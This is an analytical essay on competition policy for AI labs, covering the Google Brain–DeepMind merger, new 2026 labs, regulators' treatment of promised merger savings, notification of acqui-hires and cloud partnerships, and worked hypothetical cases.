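Forethought is very unsure whether a single project would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. That seems reasonable, since independent centres of power are hard to replace and governments have other ways to reduce racing and improve security. The same concern applies much less strongly to a merger between two of several leading labs.

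### Google Brain and DeepMind

The closest thing to a merger of two frontier labs came in April 2023, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, combined two of its own groups, DeepMind and the Brain team from Google Research. The Next Web reports that the two had become rivals. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined lab, Google DeepMind.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that combining the talent and backing it with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love (2023) described the change as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Google DeepMind (2023) also said in its announcement that it would help develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly".

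Google's Gemini models are now among the best in the world, which shows that two large research groups with different histories can combine and remain competitive. The merger may not have caused this success, though. Google also had enormous computing resources and a strong reason to focus on chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and nobody knows how well the two groups would have done apart.

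The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is even weaker evidence about competition. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, so the same shareholders already received the profits from both groups. The merger didn't remove an independent seller or change Google's incentive to raise prices, whereas a merger between labs with different owners would do both.

The case could be more informative about research variety. A researcher could compare the topics the two groups published on, the projects they ended and the people who left before and after April 2023, then check whether other labs changed in the same ways. Even then, the effect of the combination would be hard to separate from the industry's shift toward chatbots.

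Several people who left Google have since founded new labs. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, announced his departure in August 2026. That was more than three years after Google Brain merged with DeepMind, so it is weak evidence that the merger drove him out. But it shows that bringing researchers into one lab doesn't necessarily keep them there.

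### New labs in 2026

Jeff Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to build AI that can run experiments. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Dean's co-founders, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, also came from Google.

Mirendil, whose chief executive used to co-lead a team at Google DeepMind, launched in June with $200 million. It raised another $1 billion in November, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. Former DeepMind researchers also founded Emulate, which works on *world models*, or AI systems that simulate how an environment changes. Emulate was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million, according to Dina (2026) in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.

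Another young lab, Ineffable Intelligence, hopes to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors value the lab at $5 billion.

These four labs outnumber the three general-purpose model developers, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, that stopped building their own models after the acqui-hires of 2024. In 2026, large companies took over the staff or business of companies such as Hume AI and Anysphere, but these were not frontier labs. So by a simple count, new labs are appearing faster than large companies are absorbing old ones.

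That count makes the field look more competitive than it is, because none of the four is a frontier developer yet. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is slightly less than Anthropic pays SpaceX for one month of computing power. The new labs can't yet replace a leading lab as a supplier to customers or a standard of comparison for regulators.

Smaller labs may contribute more to the variety of research. World models, automated experiments and game-playing methods are alternatives to building a larger chatbot, though the leading labs work on some of these too. Investors also seem willing to fund such work before there is anything to sell. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a lab that raised $1 billion in nine months without a product.

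### How independent are they?

Some of the new labs have ties to the companies they might challenge. Google and Nvidia have invested in Mirendil, and Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop. Vaithyanathan warns that new labs' most credible sources of money are often the established labs' commercial partners, and that the quickest way to get computing power is through the same three or four providers. As a result, Vaithyanathan argues, fewer truly independent labs get built.

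Such ties affect some kinds of independence more than others. A small investor may have no say in research, so a lab that takes Google's money can still pursue an idea that Google rejected. The same lab may be less willing to criticise Google publicly or to hire many of Google's staff. If several labs rent chips from one supplier, a long outage or a change in the supplier's terms could set them all back, however different their research is.

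Two labs with no common investors or suppliers may still train their models on similar data and copy each other's safety techniques. Copying spreads good techniques, but a hidden flaw in a copied technique could affect every lab.

Asking what would be lost if a particular lab disappeared is therefore better than counting labs. A lab may be the only one pursuing an important idea even if it shares its main investor and cloud supplier with others, while a lab with entirely separate owners may build models that fail on the same questions as everyone else's.

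## How should the evidence change the review of AI deals?

Companies that want to merge can argue that the savings will make up for the lost competition. Most countries' merger rules allow this argument, but García Pabón found that it almost never decides a case. Officials could judge promised savings better. They would also need to look at hiring deals and partnerships, many of which escape merger review.

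### How authorities treat promised savings

Under the American test, savings must be verifiable, depend on the merger and prevent the harm. The test comes from the 2023 merger guidelines, which Andrew Ferguson kept in force after he became FTC chair in 2025.

American courts have changed how they treat cost savings from mergers. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court condemned a merger partly because the combined company could undersell independent shoe shops. In *Cargill* (1986), it held that a meat packer could not block a merger by arguing that a more efficient rival would cut its prices. Hovenkamp writes that the Court has never accepted efficiency as a separate defence and treats savings as part of the question of whether a merger harms competition. In 2016 a federal appeals court doubted that a separate defence "even exists". Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the FTC has begun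 to challenge mergers only in federal court, so judges' views now matter more.

In Bernile and Bauguess's study, even the companies' own estimates of savings predicted results poorly. So Hovenkamp seems too optimistic in thinking that savings are often easier to judge than harm because officials only have to look inside the companies.

In 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed how it assesses the savings companies expect from mergers. It asked for evidence in January, in *Reviewing our approach to assessing merger efficiencies*. Its new guidance, *Merger efficiencies*, took effect on 3 September and keeps the old test. Savings must make the merged company compete harder in the affected market, arrive soon enough, be likely and sufficient, depend on the merger, and benefit British customers. The CMA cites merger retrospectives, including Kwoka's book, to justify its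 caution. The agency concludes that in many cases, particularly in concentrated markets, savings don't appear or customers don't get enough of them.

The CMA did make some concessions. In a draft, it had suggested giving more weight to documents that companies wrote before they considered merging. Companies objected that nobody estimates a merger's savings before thinking of the merger, and the CMA agreed, according to its summary of responses, *Draft revised merger efficiencies guidance* (2026).

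The European Commission has never cleared a merger because of savings alone, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*. On 7 December 2026 it adopted new guidelines for mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the guidelines cover longer-term benefits from research and investment and, for the first time, killer acquisitions. The April draft invited companies to present a "theory of benefit" explaining how a merger would help customers. This theory, like the Commission's theory of harm, had to be more likely true than false.

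Wolters Kluwer doubts that this makes the two sides equal. The draft still requires separately that the savings benefit consumers, depend on the merger and be verifiable. If each condition is 75% likely to hold and they are independent, there is only a 42% chance that all three hold, so a company could have a good case on every point and still lose. But a theory of harm also depends on several conditions. For example, customers must see the two products as alternatives, and other companies must fail to take advantage of a price rise.

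The companies are partly to blame for the lack of successful claims, because relatively few have presented significant evidence of savings (Copenhagen Economics, 2026).

### Harm first, savings later

Kaplow (2021) points out in *Efficiencies in Merger Analysis* that authorities allow most mergers between competitors because the mergers might save money, yet they say that savings hardly ever decide a case. Both can be true only if a merger's harm and savings are almost never close in size, which Kaplow finds implausible. The consultancy AlixPartners also thinks it unlikely that no merger has ever had savings large enough to justify clearing it.

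Part of the problem is that officials usually look at harm first and turn to savings only if the harm seems serious. Imagine two mergers:

| | Price rise from weaker competition | Price cut from savings | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger A | 4% | None | +4% |
| Merger B | 6% | 7% | −1% |

If officials ask about savings only when the predicted price rise is above 5%, they will clear merger A without learning that it saves nothing, and customers will be worse off. The companies in merger B will have to prove their savings, and if their documents fall short, officials will block the merger and customers will lose out again.

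Kaplow argues for weighing evidence of a merger's savings and evidence of its harms together. This approach suits AI deals because the same internal plan may show that two labs would save money by cancelling a training run and identify the model that customers would lose as a result.

Kaplow also questions the preference for marginal cost savings, since all costs can change in the long run. A lab that spends less on each training run may train more models. This is a good reason not to ignore training costs altogether, but the merged lab would face weaker competition immediately, while the extra models might come years later. Kaplow takes no position on whether better analysis would lead authorities to block more mergers or fewer.

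### Asking for stronger proof when market power is greater

One proposal is to demand stronger proof of savings when a merger would add more market power. Authorities already do part of this. Under the CMA's guidance, the savings must be larger when the expected harm is larger. Under the European guidelines of 2004, they also had to be more certain.

In the selection model by Metcalfe and colleagues, the mergers that add the most market power tend to save the least, which is a reason to ask for more certainty about their savings. Suppose that half of all mergers between small competitors bring real savings, but only a fifth of mergers between leading rivals do. In both groups, companies with real savings are four times as likely to produce a convincing plan as those without. Such a plan raises the probability of real savings to 80% for the small competitors but only 50% for the leading rivals.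 Even if officials applied the same "more likely than not" standard to everyone, they would therefore need more evidence from the leading rivals.

The best objection is that nobody knows the right starting figure for AI. The one-fifth is invented, and the model behind it is theoretical. Officials who start with a very low figure may never change their minds. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, adds that gains in innovation are hard to quantify, so they would be the most likely to be discounted if officials demanded precise proof. It points out that officials accept uncertain evidence when they predict that a merger will harm innovation.

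A good compromise would be to accept rough estimates but insist on evidence that could have contradicted the companies' claims. For example, one lab could run the other's model with its own software in a supervised test before the merger. If the cost per answer barely falls, the promised saving is probably not real.

### Why a cost on every merger can backfire

A stricter rule should apply only to the deals that cause concern. Metcalfe and colleagues warn about rules that burden every merger, and such rules deter a larger share of harmless mergers than of harmful ones.

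The table uses the model's assumptions to show how many of every 100 possible mergers companies would propose when the cost of merging is 1 and when it is 2.

| Gain from market power | Proposed at a cost of 1 | Proposed at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 50 | 16 |
| 2 | 84 | 50 |

If each row has the same number of possible mergers, those with the largest gain from market power rise from 56% to 73% of all proposals. The higher cost does some good by preventing 34 of these mergers, but it is a poor way to prevent them because it also eliminates nearly all the harmless ones.

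Authorities can avoid much of this problem by first checking quickly how closely the companies compete, then asking detailed questions only where they overlap. The US Department of Justice took a step in this direction in 2026, when it began offering more targeted document requests, which Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes.

### Notifying the agencies about hires and licences

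Companies could be required to report deals in which one company hires a large part of another's staff and also pays it for a licence. Wollmann's study supports this, since it found that small mergers between competitors became much more common once they were exempt from notification.

A sensible rule would apply only when the payment is above the usual notification threshold and the founders or most of the research staff move within a year. It would not cover ordinary hiring, because a company that recruits an engineer doesn't normally pay her old employer for a licence. The rule would add little work for officials, since the six best-known AI deals of this type took place over nearly two years, while US companies reported 260 deals in November 2026 alone (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*).

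The main objection is that the agencies may lack the power to make such a rule. In October 2024 the FTC published a greatly expanded notification form. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026, according to Greenfield, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form*. Nelson's *HSR in Flux* reports that the judge found the FTC had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily.

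In March an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while the FTC appealed. The old form therefore came back into effect, though companies may still use the new one (Bromley, English and Todaro, 2026, *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial*). The case was about what companies must tell the agencies, not which deals they must report, but it still suggests that a new law would be safer than a new FTC rule.

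Another objection is that a start-up may run out of money while it waits for an answer. A short deadline would reduce this risk. Officials could also copy Brazil and call in only the deals that worry them, but companies would then be less sure whether a deal was safe.

### Looking at a company's partnerships together

An authority that reviews one investment or supply contract at a time may miss their combined effect. In the example of Google and Anthropic, Google's profits from supplying computing to Anthropic reduced its incentive to compete by more than its shares in Anthropic did. Officials could therefore review a new deal together with the companies' existing ties.

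Kaplow's criticism of the usual test for merger-specific savings supports this proposal. Officials ask whether two companies could achieve the same savings with a contract, but seldom ask whether the contract would also weaken competition. A profit-sharing contract can give two companies much the same incentives as a merger.

Vaithyanathan concedes that this approach could also catch ordinary investment, which is a serious objection. Companies would also face continuing uncertainty if officials could reopen old agreements at every renewal. One answer is to let officials consider all existing ties but change or block only the new deal. They could still challenge an older contract under the separate laws against anticompetitive agreements if they had evidence of harm.

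### When to accept a promise about safety

Two merging labs might promise to spend more on safety or to test their models for longer. Authorities should accept such a promise only if outsiders can check whether the company has kept it and someone can enforce it. One reason for caution is that OpenAI reportedly didn't keep its pledge of computing power for safety research.

Merger law has no obvious place for this kind of benefit. The European Commission has counted benefits outside the affected market only if they go to substantially the same customers the merger would harm. British law allows the CMA to consider lower prices, higher quality, greater choice and more innovation. A model that gives fewer dangerous answers could count as higher quality. It is less clear that better protection against theft would count, because most of the people it protects aren't customers.

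Regulators have some precedent for making merging companies' promises binding. The CMA's guidance allows it to accept remedies that secure a merger's benefits when it doubts that the company would otherwise deliver them. ICLE notes that the CMA considered possible price rises alongside long-term investment commitments in the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three.

Inspectors can count phone masts more easily than they can measure safety. A lab that has to employ 500 safety researchers can meet the target by retitling other employees. Competition officials also know little about testing AI models. A better condition would give a named outside tester a fixed period with each new model and forbid the lab to release the model until the tester has reported. Fines would have to be large enough to deter violations, because officials can't easily separate two labs after they combine their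 models and staff.

Even if a promise to improve safety were enforceable, the labs might be able to keep it without merging. The CMA lists licensing and investing in staff among the alternatives to merging, and a lab could do either to improve its safety work. If antitrust law stops the labs from slowing down together, an exemption for supervised agreements to slow development would harm competition less than a merger would.

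### Keeping records for later studies

When an authority approves an AI deal with conditions, it could also require the companies to preserve the data that a retrospective would need. The records would start two or three years before the deal and cover the prices customers actually paid, the cost of running each model, the computing power for each project, and spending on safety. Officials could keep the records confidential and share them only with approved researchers.

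The FTC's later success in hospital merger cases is some evidence that retrospectives are worth their cost. Outsiders can't do them for AI deals using public documents, which leave out too many of the important figures.

The best objection is that these conditions would produce a biased sample. Authorities usually attach conditions only to deals that worry them, and researchers would have no similar records from harmless deals or from labs that didn't merge. A merged company that knew researchers were watching might also delay a price rise until the reporting period ended.

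The FTC could get a better sample by ordering all the leading labs to provide the same data, much as it ordered documents for its study of partnerships. It could ask smaller companies for much less. The Texas ruling shows that judges may reject a reporting burden the FTC can't justify, so a short list of figures that the labs already collect would have the best chance of surviving a court challenge.

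### The case for lighter review

Most mergers do no measurable harm. Hovenkamp estimates that the United States has 15,000 to 25,000 mergers a year, of which companies have to report perhaps 10% to 15%. The US agencies challenged 32 in fiscal 2024. In the European Union, authorities have approved more than 99% of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). So the argument for lighter review is mainly about delay and the few large deals that officials might wrongly block.

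Delaying a merger is unusually expensive in AI. If a merger would bring customers $1 billion of benefits a year, a nine-month review would cost them $750 million. The companies' models may also be out of date before officials finish studying them. A fast review is valuable when the merging companies have little overlap, but a lasting loss of competition between leading labs could easily cost more than nine months of delay.

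ICLE also argues that contracts are often a poor substitute for a merger, because they are costly to negotiate and each company may fear becoming dependent on the other. The power plant study gives this argument some support, since minority stakes brought no gain comparable to the gain from a new owner.

Start-ups need investors, who want to be able to sell their stakes later. The new European guidelines include an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that the Commission considers harmless. In the April draft, the shield covered mergers between companies with overlapping research if their combined market share was below 40% and at least three independent companies had comparable projects, according to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, objected that the draft denied parts of the shield to the largest companies in a market and to the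 digital platforms that EU law calls gatekeepers. But the exclusion fits the evidence from the drug industry, where buyers were most likely to drop competing projects when they had few other competitors.

The argument about foreign competition has been especially influential in Europe. In his report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi called for companies with "sufficient scale to compete with Chinese and American superstar companies". A merger of two small European AI developers could help them compete without removing a leading lab. The argument is much weaker for the largest American labs, which can already raise enormous sums on their own. Foreign models can make an American merger less harmful if customers are willing to switch to them, and officials can test directly whether customers would switch.

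Blocking a good merger also does harm, so officials should consider the size and probability of each outcome. If a deal has a 70% chance of costing customers $1 billion and a 30% chance of bringing them $5 billion, customers gain $800 million on average. Officials who asked only whether harm was more likely than not would block it. The same arithmetic can justify blocking a deal that will probably do no harm, if the possible harm is large enough.

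European consumer advocates read the record the opposite way. *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026) argues that mergers have on average raised markups and reduced innovation. Results in the retrospectives vary widely, so both sides can find some support in them. That variation supports faster approval for most AI deals and much tougher questions for the few that join close competitors.

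### Two leading labs merge

In a hypothetical market, five labs have shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%. If the largest lab bought one of the labs with 20%, the HHI would rise by 1,200 points, from 2,150 to 3,350. Both the increase and the final level would be far above the thresholds at which the 2023 US guidelines presume harm. The merged lab's 50% share would also be too large for the European draft's Innovation Shield.

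Officials should start from the position that this merger is harmful, and first find out where each lab's customers would go if that lab raised its price. The table uses Werden's formula, adjusted for labs of different sizes, and assumes a 50% margin for both.

| Customers switching between the two labs | Cost cut needed at the larger lab | Cost cut needed at the smaller lab |
|---|---|---|
| As many as market shares suggest | 44% | 54% |
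| Half as many | 17% | 22% |
| A tenth as many | 3% | 4% |

The fuel saving at power plants was about 2%, and ordinary savings of that size would come close to preventing a price rise only in the last row. The labs would need strong evidence that they belong in that row, such as records showing that almost all departing customers choose a lab outside the merger or an open model. Officials would then have to consider whether the merger could still reduce research, because two labs that compete weakly today may plan to compete directly with their next models.

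If the labs claim savings of 40% or more, officials should ask why one lab can't license its methods to the other, and what would happen to the three remaining labs. The CMA recognises that a merged company's savings could in principle give it a lead that rivals can't overcome and drive them out, though it expects such cases to be rare.

The decision is most likely to change if the smaller lab is about to fail. If it can't pay for its next model and no other buyer will take it, blocking the merger might not preserve a fifth lab. Officials should check whether it has really looked for other buyers, including the labs with 15%. A sale to one of them would add only 600 points to the HHI and create a second large competitor.

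A partial remedy, such as having the merged company sell the smaller lab's current model, looks unpromising. The buyer would also need the lab's researchers and enough computing power to develop the next model, and the researchers might refuse to move.

### A developer hires a 40-person team

If a frontier developer hires all 40 employees of a start-up and pays $300 million for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, officials should require notification and quickly ask a few questions. They have no good reason to presume the deal is harmful, because killer acquisitions were a small minority of deals even in the drug industry.

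What the team was building matters most. If it made a tool for testing software, the deal probably does little harm as long as other labs can still get something similar. If it was training a general-purpose model, officials should ask how good the latest version was and whether the company could have paid for the next one. A funding offer signed shortly before the deal would be strong evidence that the deal removed a possible competitor.

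Officials should also ask why the developer paid $300 million. Its internal documents may show that it values the team's skills and has already assigned the computing power the team needs, or that it mainly wanted to stop a rival from hiring the same people. The latter motive, or a plan to end a promising project, would justify a full investigation.

Even a good screen will produce many false alarms. Suppose six of every 100 such deals are harmful, and a screen catches five of them but also flags ten of the 94 harmless ones. Two-thirds of the flagged deals would then be harmless, so a flag should lead to more questions, not an automatic ban.

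If officials find a problem, they could require the developer to let the start-up license its models to anyone, give up any agreement that stops the researchers it hired from leaving for a competitor, and release the code of projects that it abandons. These remedies would do little harm to a developer that wanted only the researchers' skills. Officials shouldn't order the researchers back to their old jobs.

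### A cloud company buys 15% of a lab

If a cloud company invests in a lab in return for 15% of its shares and a ten-year contract to supply computing power, reviewers should examine the contract more closely than the shares. A stake this small gives the cloud company little reason to cut off the lab's competitors.

Officials should ask how much of the lab's business the contract closes to other suppliers, now and later. Suppose the lab spends $10 billion on computing power in the first year and must spend at least $8 billion a year with its partner. If its spending grows by 50% a year, it will reach $22.5 billion in the third year, and the minimum will cover only 36% of that. But if the contract requires the lab to buy 80% of its computing power from the partner, other suppliers can compete for only a fifth of its business for ten years. Officials should therefore worry much less about a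 fixed minimum than about a percentage when the lab is growing.

Officials should also ask what the cloud company learns about the lab, what other labs it supplies or partly owns, and whether the lab could afford its next model without the deal. They should approve the deal quickly if the cloud company has no models of its own, the contract has a fixed minimum, and the lab can buy from anyone else.

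The decision should change if the cloud company trains competing models and the contract gives it both exclusivity and access to the lab's methods. Officials could then approve the investment on condition that the exclusivity ends after a few years and that employees who see the lab's information don't work on the cloud company's models. The FTC required a similar separation when PepsiCo and Coca-Cola bought their bottlers.

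Kaplow's analysis supports trying such conditions before blocking the whole deal. A small shared interest can bring two companies much of the benefit of working together, while the harm to competition may grow faster as their interests become closer. A 15% stake with an open supply contract may therefore be worth allowing even if a full takeover of the same lab would not be. If the companies say the deal makes no sense without exclusivity, officials should ask them to show which investment they would not make without it. A data centre that only this lab could use would be a good reason for a long commitment, but chips that the cloud company could easily rent to others would not.
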